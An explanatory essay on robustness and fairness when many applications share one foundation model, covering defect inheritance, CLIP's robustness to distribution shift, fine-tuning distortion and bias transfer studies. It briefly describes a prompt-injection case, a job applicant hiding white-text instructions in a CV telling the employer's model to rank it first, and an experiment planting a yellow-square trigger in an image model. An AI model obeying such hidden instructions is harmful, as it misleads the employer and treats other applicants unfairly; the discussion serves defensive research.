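# Robustness and fairness when many tasks share one foundation model

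## From one model per task to one model for many tasks

A foundation model is a machine-learning model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They chose "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and serves as the common base for other systems. Developers train the older kind of model, a task-specific model, from the start on data for one task.

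Since about 2018, organisations have replaced many task-specific models with a few foundation models. This consolidation changes two long-standing problems in machine learning, robustness and fairness. Robustness concerns whether a system still works under new conditions or under attack. Fairness concerns whom a system fails and, once many systems share a model, how many of them fail the same person.

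Ten years ago, a bank, a hospital and an employer might each have trained their own classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The bank would have used past loans to predict who would default, the hospital old referral letters to pick out urgent patients, and the employer earlier hiring decisions to select CVs for a recruiter to read. The three classifiers would have shared no data and no weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Today all three organisations may send their files to the same foundation model, run by the same company. Each then has its own application, a system built on a foundation model for a particular use.

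Adaptation fits the model to that use, and some methods change the model more than others. The employer can prompt the model by sending it instructions in ordinary language, and perhaps a few sample CVs with the right decisions, along with each new CV. This leaves the weights unchanged. The bank might instead freeze the model and train only a small part on top of it, such as a new final layer. Bommasani and colleagues report that such methods sometimes match full retraining while updating a thousand times fewer parameters. If the hospital has a large archive of labelled letters, it can fine-tune the model, which means continuing the training on its own data so that the model's weights change. The choice depends on the computing budget, the amount of task data, and what the supplier allows. If the supplier sells only the model's outputs, customers can adapt it only by prompting.

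### How the model itself came to be shared

Bommasani and colleagues describe a history in which tasks came to share more and more of the system. In the 1990s machine learning began to replace hand-written rules, and a single generic learning algorithm, such as logistic regression, could power a wide range of applications. Most other parts of the system remained separate. For language and images in particular, experts still had to write code for each domain to turn raw sentences or pixels into features the algorithm could use.

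Around 2010, deep neural networks replaced much of that hand work because they learn features from raw inputs during training. Engineers could then use the same architecture (arrangement of layers) for many applications, though they still trained new weights for many of them.

Sharing the weights themselves became common at the end of 2018, first in language processing. Developers had known for decades how to train a network on one task and reuse what it learned for another, but the cost of labelling data by hand had held them back. Self-supervised training removes that cost by deriving the training task from the data itself. Google's language model BERT, for instance, learned by predicting words that its developers had blanked out of ordinary sentences. Faster chips, far more text and the Transformer, an architecture that makes good use of parallel hardware, also made the change possible.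 Before 2019 such models were one subfield of language research among several. By 2021 almost every leading language system was an adaptation of BERT or one of a few models like it. OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters compared with its predecessor's 1.5 billion, could then be adapted by prompt alone, an ability its developers had neither trained for nor expected.

If the bank and the employer both use logistic regression, they share only a method, so a fault in the bank's loan records doesn't affect the employer's model. But if they use the same weights, both inherit what the model learned in training, including any faults.

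Builders in late 2026 seldom change those weights. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams about agents, which are systems that combine a foundation model with tools and memory to carry out tasks of many steps. Of those teams, interviewed between April and November 2025, 14 used off-the-shelf models without tuning the weights, and 17 used closed models, whose suppliers don't release the weights. The move away from fine-tuning has since gone further. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026 and will take no new fine-tuning jobs from existing customers after 6 January 2027, according to its *Deprecations* page. Marshall (2026) reports in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* that PayPal has cut back on fine-tuning because it had to repeat the work for every new model. Builders now mostly write a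 prompt, a set of tools and a harness, which is the code that gives the model its instructions and controls which tools it can call. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) report in *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, that 40% of respondents from large organisations were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

Consolidation has stopped at a few models rather than one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 prominent agents, nearly all of which depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Nine of the 30 let the customer choose between suppliers. Of the deployed systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed, 59% used more than one model, sometimes to save money on easy subtasks and sometimes because moving a part from an older model to a newer one would break it.

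### Robustness, fairness and attack surface

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Robustness to distribution shift is the ability to keep working despite that difference. The hospital's classifier needs this robustness when a rural clinic starts sending patients, because the clinic's doctors write quite different letters.

Adversarial robustness is correct behaviour on inputs chosen to make the model fail. For example, a job applicant might hide an instruction in white text in a CV, telling the employer's model to rank the CV first. A low average error rate offers little protection, because an attacker looks for the worst case.

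Group fairness requires a chosen statistic, such as the share of applicants approved or the share of creditworthy applicants refused, to be equal or nearly equal across groups such as men and women. Individual fairness requires that two people who are alike in the respects that matter to a decision receive similar decisions. Meeting the group standard does not guarantee the individual one, because a bank can approve men and women at the same rate and still refuse one of two applicants with identical finances.

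A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker can influence it or extract something from it. For the bank's old classifier, these points were mainly the loan records, the application form and the bank's computers. An application built on a foundation model adds the prompt, the tools, the supplier's systems and the public web pages the supplier trained the model on.

### The inheritance argument and the case for one repair

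The main worry about consolidation is an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Many applications use one foundation model.
2. Adaptation leaves the defects of that model in place.
3. So the applications fail together.

Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2021 that adapted models "blindly" inherit any flaw in the foundation model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same argument about healthcare, finance and education, where faults in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has named concentration among model suppliers as a channel for systemic risk, according to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026). The reasoning is that each bank may have good reasons to choose the most popular model, but no bank can see how many others have done the same.

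There is good evidence that many applications draw on few models. Whether adaptation leaves defects in place is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by defect. Bommasani and colleagues themselves allow for exceptions. They write that a model that can produce toxic text might be tolerable if the application takes precautions such as filtering its output. Similarly, the employer's harness could remove names from CVs before the model receives them.

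An application can also inherit a defect without failing because of it. If the shared model often misreads abbreviations for drug doses, all three organisations have that defect, but only the hospital is likely to suffer from it. How often a defect matters across unrelated tasks depends on how much of the model's internal machinery those tasks share, which Bommasani and colleagues treated as an open question. They thought it unlikely, for instance, that the parameters GPT-3 uses for arithmetic have much to do with those it uses to translate English into French. The conclusion that applications fail together is therefore safest for defects in abilities they all need, such as reading ordinary prose or telling an instruction apart from the text it applies to.

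The counter-argument is that repairs can spread the same way. If one model serves the bank, the hospital and the employer, one improvement to it reaches all three. Stanford HAI's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021), by Bommasani and his colleague Percy Liang, says that developers can concentrate their work on robustness and bias on a small number of models, but that these models also become single points of failure, meaning that everything that depends on them fails when they do. Staufer and colleagues make a similar point about testing, since outside evaluators have only a handful of models to examine, whereas the employer may never have had the staff to examine its old classifier.

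Bommasani and colleagues compare the foundation model's role in security to that of an operating system. Thousands of programs rely on one operating system, which makes it a prime target for attack. Its maker can also spend far more on defending it than the maker of any one program could, so it can act as a security choke point, a shared component where one defence protects everything that depends on it. But a secure operating system does not make a carelessly written program safe, and an application built on a sound model likewise still needs its own protections.

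The comparison understates how hard it is to repair a foundation model without changing its other behaviour. The maker of an operating system can usually fix a fault and leave the behaviour that programs rely on unchanged. Model suppliers find this much harder, because no specification sets out what a model will do with a given prompt. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, told Marshall that "a new model just maybe acts differently." The survey that Marshall reports, of people working on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, suggests how much work this can create. Among respondents whose companies had replaced the model inside a working application in the past year, 70% said it took a few weeks or more of extra engineering. For 45%, performance dropped and the company had to rework the application, or it went back to the old model. Adopting a repaired version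 of the same model is likely to be easier than many of these replacements, so the figures may overstate the difficulty.

Even so, repairs tend to arrive unevenly. A defect is present in every application from the day it launches, but a repair that comes as a new version reaches each application only when its owner has tested and adopted it. OpenAI sells dated versions of its models and normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available one, so a cautious hospital can stay on a flawed version for months after a better one exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes more broadly that fixing problems after deployment is difficult because it disrupts operations.

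### Ten applications, one model

Simple arithmetic on two hypothetical cases shows what consolidation changes and what it doesn't. In the first, ten organisations each have their own model, and each model has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, independently of the others. In the second, all ten run applications of one shared model, which also has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and any flaw disables all ten.

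| | Ten separate models | Ten applications of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 10⁻²⁰ | 1% |

The expected number of failures is 10 × 0.01, or 0.1, in both cases. With separate models, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, and the chance that all fail is 0.01¹⁰. With a shared model, either every task fails or none does.

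Which arrangement is better depends on the kind of harm. If ten failures are ten times as bad as one, the two are equally risky. If a single failure would be a disaster, as with ten laboratories that each guard a dangerous pathogen, a shared model makes disaster nearly ten times less likely. A shared model is worse when people need an alternative. A borrower wrongly refused by one bank can try another, but that doesn't help if all ten banks refuse her for the same reason. When systems all fail the same people more often than chance would predict, researchers call it outcome homogenization.

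The figure of 10⁻²⁰ also understates the risk of separate models all failing together, because they were never fully independent. Ten banks that trained on similar loan records, with few recent immigrants in them, would have produced ten models that tended to misjudge the same people. The assumption of an equal 1% chance may in turn overstate the risk of a shared model, because its supplier can afford more testing. If testing cut that risk to 0.1%, the expected number of failures would fall to 0.01, a tenth of the number for separate models. The chance of losing all ten at once would be 0.1%, still far higher than 10⁻²⁰.

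These figures depend mostly on the assumption that a flaw in the model disables every application. If each organisation's own adaptation instead has an even chance of neutralising the flaw, independently of the others, the expected number of failures halves to 0.05. The chance that all ten fail drops from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000 (0.01 × 0.5¹⁰). Even if adaptation neutralises the flaw only one time in ten, the chance that all ten fail drops from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 290.

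## Robustness to conditions the model was not trained for

The hospital's old classifier was trained on one hospital's referral letters, so a rural clinic's letters differed from its training data. A foundation model's training data probably includes many styles of medical writing. The main reason to expect consolidation to help with distribution shift is that, with broader training data, fewer conditions in use will differ from what the model was trained on.

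Bommasani and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that estimates poverty from satellite images. Its developer first trains it on unlabelled images from around the world, then fine-tunes it on labelled examples from Nigeria and uses it in Malawi, where labels are scarce. A task-specific model would have learned from Nigeria alone. The foundation model's features, the internal quantities it computes from each image, already reflect what Malawi looks like, so what it learns about poverty in Nigeria is more likely to hold in Malawi.

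### Effective robustness

Most of the evidence comes from image classification. The standard dataset, ImageNet, has about 1.2 million labelled training images in 1,000 categories and a separate test set. Researchers have built other test sets that use the same categories under different conditions. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected by the original procedure, ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, and ImageNet Sketch consists of black-and-white drawings. These changes in conditions are called natural shifts because the images are unaltered, while synthetic shifts are made by adding effects such as blur or noise to existing images.

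Accuracy on a shifted test set is a poor measure of robustness on its own. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give the example of a model that scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with only 5 for the first.

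Models that do better on the ordinary test usually do better on the shifted test too, and the relationship is regular enough to serve as a baseline. Taori and colleagues plotted the two scores for 78 models trained on ImageNet without any special robustness technique, and fitted a straight line on axes that stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. The line gives β(x), the shifted accuracy to expect from a model that scores x on the ordinary test. A model's effective robustness, ρ, is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

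ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test. If the line predicts 64% on the shifted test and the model scores 70%, its effective robustness is 6 percentage points.

A technique can raise effective robustness (ρ) and still reduce a model's accuracy on shifted data, if it lowers ordinary accuracy enough. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data with the technique minus accuracy on the same data without it. On a test made of neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist adversarial inputs had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But among those built on ResNet-50, a standard image network, the training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points.

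Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 models, 86 of which used some technique meant to improve robustness. Most techniques gave no effective robustness on natural shifts, and success on synthetic shifts predicted little about success on natural ones. Only larger and more diverse training data helped on several natural shifts, but not reliably. Of two models trained on the same Google collection of 300 million images, one was 1.1 points above the line and the other was 0.23 points below it.

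### CLIP and a ResNet with the same score

OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, did far better. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the web, each paired with its accompanying text. CLIP learned to match each image to the right text among 32,768 candidates. To use it as a classifier, a builder writes a short description of each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP selects the one that best fits the image. Researchers call this zero-shot use because the builder supplies no labelled examples.

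Bommasani and colleagues compare CLIP with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. (The textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes the comparison model as a ResNet-101, a deeper ResNet.) Both models score 76% on ImageNet, but CLIP scores 6 points higher on ImageNetV2 and 35 points higher on ImageNet Sketch. Because the models score equally on ImageNet, general accuracy can't explain these gaps. An ordinary ResNet lies near the baseline, so the gaps are also rough estimates of CLIP's effective robustness.

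OpenAI's post introducing CLIP compares a conventional ImageNet model to a student who has revised only from past exam papers. CLIP had not been trained on ImageNet's training examples. To test the comparison, OpenAI fitted a simple classifier on top of CLIP's features using ImageNet data. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10%, but average accuracy on seven other datasets did not improve.

That result suggests that some of CLIP's effective robustness comes from how it is measured. The models that define the baseline were all trained on ImageNet, which inflates their ordinary scores relative to their shifted ones. CLIP's ordinary score is not inflated in this way, so the baseline predicts too low a shifted score for it. Even so, CLIP classifies many more of the drawings correctly, which matters more to users than its effective robustness.

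*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) confirmed that CLIP is more robust than standard models to natural distribution shifts, but found it generally no more robust on the rest of the benchmark, which included synthetic shifts.

### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

CLIP differs from a conventional image model in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kinds of images, the use of language in training, the use of written descriptions at test time, and the training objective of matching images to text.

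To isolate the effect of language, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet images from the photo site Flickr. They trained one model on the images and this text with CLIP's method, and another on the same images with category labels. The model trained with text was no more robust than the baseline predicts. In a second experiment, with 15 million Flickr images, they trained a network on the images alone, without a language model, then fine-tuned it with labels obtained by searching the captions for category names. Its accuracy was similar to that of CLIP's method on the same data. Earlier work had already shown that training on a random subset of the images lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which is evidence against dataset size as the cause of CLIP's robustness.

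Fang and colleagues concluded that the diversity of the training images explains nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Language helps indirectly, because captions let developers train on varied images that nobody has labelled.

Diverse training data could help for two reasons. Varied photographs might teach a model features general enough to work on drawings. Or CLIP's training data, which came from the web, might already have included many drawings, in which case ImageNet Sketch did not test CLIP under a new condition.

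In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) first searched LAION-400M for near copies of the test images. LAION-400M is a public collection of image-text pairs that other researchers have used to reproduce CLIP. About 3.1% of the ImageNet Sketch images had near duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's own training set. Accuracy rose with similarity, from 35% on sketches with no close counterpart in the training data to 69% on sketches with a duplicate.

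They then removed every training image that resembled a test sketch more closely than anything in ImageNet did. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on ImageNet Sketch, compared with 50.2% for one trained on the full set. The baseline predicts about 14% for a model with its ImageNet score, so near copies explained about 5 of the 36 points by which CLIP beat the baseline.

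The procedure removed a sketch of a dog if the test contained a similar one, but it left sketches of many other things. A year later, several of the same researchers found that after they had removed near matches to six test sets at once, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were still renditions, meaning drawings, paintings and other pictures with simplified textures (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). So they labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained a classifier on most of them to tell photographs from renditions, and used it to assemble 57 million images that were almost all photographs. They cleaned the test sets the same way. The table gives the accuracy of CLIP models trained from scratch on equal numbers of images.

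| 57 million training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained none. The drop was proportionally similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, which gives some reason to expect it at larger scales too. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD [out-of-distribution] generalization".

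This is largely right for drawings, but the paper's own results are more favorable to CLIP on photographs. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a third set of difficult photographs, the model trained only on photographs had as much effective robustness as models trained on the full web mixture. Drawings in CLIP's training data therefore probably account for most of its 35-point lead on ImageNet Sketch, but its 6-point lead on ImageNetV2 doesn't depend on them. Photographs also helped somewhat with drawings, because models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

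### What "out of distribution" means for a model trained on the web

Whether a test set is out of distribution depends on the model's training data. ImageNet Sketch is a large shift for a ResNet trained on ImageNet but a much smaller one for CLIP. When the training data are secret, outsiders can't tell how large the shift is. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data. *Multimodal Deep Learning* points out that other researchers therefore have to rely on OpenAI's own analysis of how much the data overlap with the test sets.

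It may not matter to the hospital why a model copes with the rural clinic's letters, since patients benefit even if similar letters were in the training data. Broad coverage is a good way to achieve robustness. A high score misleads only when the test items themselves were in the training data, because the score is then little evidence of how the model handles other letters. But the hospital will sometimes meet something that no training set contained, such as a new disease or a new format for records. The results for CLIP justify less confidence in a model's performance in those cases than on letters similar to its training data.

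A foundation model's training data can have gaps even for easy tasks. OpenAI reports that zero-shot CLIP correctly read only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a classic test set, while humans manage 99.75%. The company describes this as poor generalisation to images that CLIP's training data did not cover. *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports 99.1% for LeNet, a small, early task-specific network.

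Fixed test sets also become less informative with age, since researchers keep choosing the methods that score well on them. Zhang and colleagues propose generating new test images. Their program alters an image step by step to make the model under test fail, and keeps each alteration only if a majority of several foundation models, including CLIP, still assign the original label. The score is accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals. A ResNet-50 kept 40% of its accuracy and Swin, a newer type of network, kept 67%. However, the program rejects an altered image if most of the foundation models doing the labeling get it wrong, so the test tends to miss the failures that foundation models have in common. Those failures matter when many tasks share one model.

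### How fine-tuning can lose the gain

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can undo some of the benefits of broad training. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared three ways of adapting a model on ten datasets with distribution shifts. In the table, "ordinary" means new examples of the same kind as the adaptation data.

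| Adaptation method | Average ordinary accuracy | Average shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Train only the top layer | 83% | 66% |
| Fine-tune all the weights | 85% | 59% |
| Train the top layer first, then fine-tune all the weights | about 86% | about 69% |

A builder who compared only ordinary accuracy would choose full fine-tuning over training the top layer alone, even though full fine-tuning is 7 points less accurate when the data shifts away from the training distribution.

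A toy example shows how this happens. Suppose each input is two numbers, a and b, and the correct output is 20a + 20b. The pretrained model computes one feature, 3a + 3b, and the new top layer multiplies it by a number that starts at zero. In all the adaptation examples, b is 0.

If the builder trains only the top layer, its multiplier has to turn 3a into 20a, so it becomes 20/3. The model then computes 20a + 20b, which is correct for every input, including those with a nonzero b.

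Full fine-tuning changes the multiplier and the feature together. Because b is always 0 in the adaptation data, the feature's weight on b gets no training signal and stays at 3. With very small training steps, the multiplier ends at 4 and the feature at 5a + 3b, so the model computes 20a + 12b. This is correct on that data, but when b is not 0, the part of the answer that depends on b is 40% too low.

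Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion and prove that it occurs in a general version of the example, with many inputs and features. The model is f(x) = vᵀBx, where the matrix B computes the features and the vector v is the top layer. Training changes B only in directions that occur in the adaptation data. The top layer adjusts to the changed features and then fits the unchanged ones badly. Stopping early doesn't solve the problem in their analysis, because the model does worse under shift throughout fine-tuning than one with only a new top layer.

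The remedy is to train the top layer first. In the toy example, the multiplier would already be 20/3 when fine-tuning began, so the error on the adaptation data would be zero and the feature would not move. In experiments with real networks, features moved 10 to 100 times less than in ordinary fine-tuning.

Full fine-tuning can do worse under distribution shift than training the top layer alone, but Kumar and colleagues found that it could do better when the pretrained features were of lower quality or when the new data closely resembled the adaptation data.

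A different remedy works after fine-tuning is complete. Wortsman and colleagues, in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), average the weights from before and after:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Here θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ₁ for the fine-tuned weights, and α for a number between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, a weight that went from 0.2 to 0.6 during fine-tuning becomes 0.4. The result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than the original. Averaging works because fine-tuning starts from the original weights, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two models. The averaged models were more accurate under shift than the fine-tuned ones and remained highly accurate on the fine-tuning task.

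*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) later applied the same averaging to language models fine-tuned on reasoning problems. As fine-tuning went on, the models' first answers became more accurate but their answers grew less varied. Averaging recovered much of the variety without losing the accuracy. The tests were mathematics problems, so they don't settle whether averaging also protects language models against distribution shift.

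Both remedies require access to the weights, which most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed did not have. A team that only prompts a closed model can't distort its features, but suppliers fine-tune their models before selling them. If that fine-tuning makes a model less robust, every customer is affected, and none of them can fix it by averaging weights.

### Misleading correlations, change over time and specialised domains

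Broad training data help least when they are misleading. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in use. Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a model may learn to recognise cows partly by the grass and then miss a cow on a beach. In medicine, a classifier may learn to rely on the marks surgeons draw on skin.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that pretraining can reduce this problem or make it worse. A broad dataset may include enough cows on beaches to correct the error, and there is evidence that pretrained language models learn quickly from such counterexamples. But if the correlation is also in the pretraining data, as some demographic biases are, the model can carry it into applications whose data never contained it. They also note that increasing model size does not solve the problem by itself.

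Recent work on robots suggests that more varied images are not always enough either. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) studies foundation models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. The researchers adapted the models on a standard set of tasks, then changed visual conditions such as backgrounds and lighting. Their method, which aims to stop the model from relying on incidental visual cues, succeeded 69.1% of the time, compared with 57.7% for the best existing model. An ordinary model trained on the same artificially varied images, but with the usual training objective, did worse than theirs under all four kinds of change. Fang and colleagues' finding that diverse data explain CLIP's robustness may therefore not apply to the much narrower variety that a builder can add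 during adaptation.

No training set can cover changes that happen after it is collected. In 2021 Bommasani and colleagues reported that language models could not handle changed facts or changed usage without retraining. Builders can now work around much of this by giving a model a search tool or adding current documents to the prompt, but that helps only when something prompts a person or the model to look for newer information. A model that was trained before a new drug appeared may treat its name as a misspelling of an older one and not search for it. Applications that share one model also share its training cut-off, so they go out of date together, whereas separate models trained in different years would go out of date at different times.

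Foundation models were also clearly weak in specialised domains in 2021. Bommasani and colleagues reported that CLIP's zero-shot accuracy fell greatly on satellite images, and that pretraining on ImageNet did little to improve large models' performance on medical images. Continued training on data from the domain helped with satellite images and specialised text, although the results on feature distortion suggest that such training can make a model perform worse outside that domain.

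The figures for CLIP are too old to apply to the multimodal models of late 2026, but the general problem remains. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, warns that models that do well on everyday photographs may do much worse on medical images, charts, documents and screenshots. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) likewise concludes from recent tests that these models' performance can be fragile when their inputs change. It adds that most such tests degrade the image, for instance by blurring it, so they examine perception and reveal less about whether a model still reasons correctly when a picture contains clear but distracting content.

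Effective robustness is also harder to calculate for these models because it requires a group of comparison models trained on the ordinary data for the same task, and nobody has trained dozens of models to sort one hospital's letters. The hospital can still run a simpler check. Its doctors can label a few hundred of the rural clinic's letters, then compare the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the hospital's own. They should repeat the comparison with several wordings of the prompt. OpenAI found that CLIP's accuracy could depend on how the builder phrased the categories, and *From Pixels to Prompts* notes that current benchmarks rarely vary the prompt systematically.

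## Whether a shared model passes its biases to its applications

The inheritance argument assumes that a model's defects survive adaptation. Researchers have tested this assumption for social bias, meaning a systematic difference in how a model describes or treats social groups. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) named this form of the assumption the bias transfer hypothesis, which holds that social biases a language model absorbs in pretraining turn into harmful behaviour on particular tasks after the model is adapted.

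Suppose the employer's model has learned from the web to associate surgeons with men. The hypothesis implies that it will underrate the CVs of women surgeons. This prediction combines three claims: the foundation model contains the bias, the bias survives adaptation, and it changes decisions about people. Each claim can be true without the next, since adaptation can remove a bias and a bias that survives may not affect any decision.

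### How researchers measure bias

Researchers call a measurement intrinsic if they take it on the model itself, before it has a task. For years the most common one was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It applies to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language system, and relies on the fact that words used in similar ways have similar embeddings. For each word w, the test computes

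s(w) = average similarity of w to career words − average similarity of w to family words

It then totals s(w) over a list of male words, subtracts the total for a list of female words, and divides by the standard deviation. A positive score means the male words are more closely associated with careers. For models that predict text, Steed and colleagues compared the probabilities of "she" and "he" in sentences such as "she is a surgeon". They corrected for how probable each pronoun is when the occupation is masked.

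Extrinsic measurements concern what an application does. One kind compares error rates between groups. If a classifier recognises 78% of the male surgeons in a set of biographies and 60% of the female ones, its true positive rate is 1.3 times as high for men. Another kind compares the application's decisions on two copies of a file that differ only in the person's name.

Researchers can test whether an application inherits a bias by changing that bias in the foundation model and checking whether the application's bias changes too. This is better evidence than a correlation between intrinsic bias, measured in the foundation model, and extrinsic bias, measured in the application. The web text used in pretraining and the data for a task often contain the same stereotypes, so the two measurements can correlate even if the application has inherited nothing.

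### Fine-tuned language models

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, for two tasks. One was to identify a person's occupation from an online biography with the pronouns removed, using more than 400,000 biographies in 28 occupations. The other was to flag toxic comments, using nearly 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they removed an estimated "bias direction" from the model's embeddings at various strengths, added random noise to the embeddings, or replaced all the weights with random ones, which amounts to no pretraining.

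Debiasing hardly changed the occupation classifier, which at every strength of debiasing was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". Even without pretraining, the gaps across occupations had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the usual pretrained classifier. For toxicity the correlation was lower, at 0.64, but the largest biases did not shrink.

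In a regression, the fine-tuning data appeared to be the main source of the bias. A 10% increase in the share of an occupation's biographies that used "she" was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates. Reducing the foundation model's bias by the amount that debiasing had achieved for nurses was associated with a rise of only 0.5% in that ratio.

Pretraining still mattered. When Steed and colleagues deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term such as "gay" from the toxicity data, the pretrained model kept nearly the same biases (a correlation of 0.93). A model without pretraining lost the pattern, but a few mentions in the fine-tuning data were enough to bring it back. So for this task, pretraining and the task data could each produce the bias without the other. Debiasing a foundation model can therefore fail even when the model is biased,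 because fine-tuning can put the bias back.

Bias mitigation can carry over to a new application when it targets a specific error on a related task. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) also started from RoBERTa. They fine-tuned it to detect hate speech in posts from the social network Gab, with a penalty for relying on words that name groups, such as "Muslim". The penalty grew with how much removing the word changed the model's output. They then replaced the top layer and fine-tuned the model on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, without any penalty. The table shows how often the resulting classifiers wrongly flagged harmless *New York Times* sentences that mention such groups. F1 measures accuracy, counting both missed hate speech and false alarms.

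| Training before the Stormfront data | F1 on Stormfront | Harmless sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 53.7 | 26.9% |
| Gab, without the penalty | 55.8 | 23.0% |
| Gab, with the penalty | 56.4 | 18.8% |

About half of the improvement came from extra practice at detecting hate speech and the rest from the penalty, although the figure in the first row varied by about 10 points between runs. Freezing the lower layers was meant to preserve the mitigation, but in this case it raised the rate of false alarms to 35.4%. The method also did not work for coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. Models did better on stereotypical sentences than on counter-stereotypical ones, by 8.0 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 9.3 points after the two-stage procedure. Attempts to mitigate several biases in one model also gave unstable results.

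Steed and colleagues removed a general association from the embeddings, whereas Jin and colleagues trained the model not to make a particular mistake and then tested it for that mistake. A supplier's mitigation is therefore more likely to help an application whose task resembles the one the supplier trained on.

### Why intrinsic scores are poor predictors

Few developers can repeat such experiments on a commercial model, but they would not need to if an intrinsic score reliably predicted bias in applications. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this across hundreds of trained models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They made word embeddings more or less biased, froze them, and trained systems on top for coreference in English and for hate-speech detection in English and Spanish. WEAT, an intrinsic metric, did not correlate consistently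 with application bias across tasks and languages. The correlation was moderately positive for coreference with one of the two embedding methods, and negative under some other conditions.

The two measurements correlated poorly partly because they covered different things. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the application tests. The correlation became moderate to high for coreference but remained weak or absent for hate speech. Even for coreference, the application was still biased when the WEAT score was zero, with a gap of about 0.1 in F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1) between the two kinds of sentence.

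*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) retested an intrinsic measure of gender bias that had correlated strongly with bias in an application when researchers computed both on the same dataset. The correlation nearly vanished (r² = 0.025) when they computed the intrinsic measure on a different dataset. A bias score thus describes a model on a particular test set and may not hold for the same model on another.

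### What image models add

Researchers can deliberately introduce a bias into an image model and test whether it remains after adaptation. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs and trained a network on the altered dataset. They then adapted the network to other tasks using images without squares. Adding a square to a test image still caused errors, and did so more often when they had retrained only the top layer than when they had fine-tuned all the weights.

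The cause is closely related to the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues described. If no task image contains anything like a yellow square, training does not penalize the model for responding to one.

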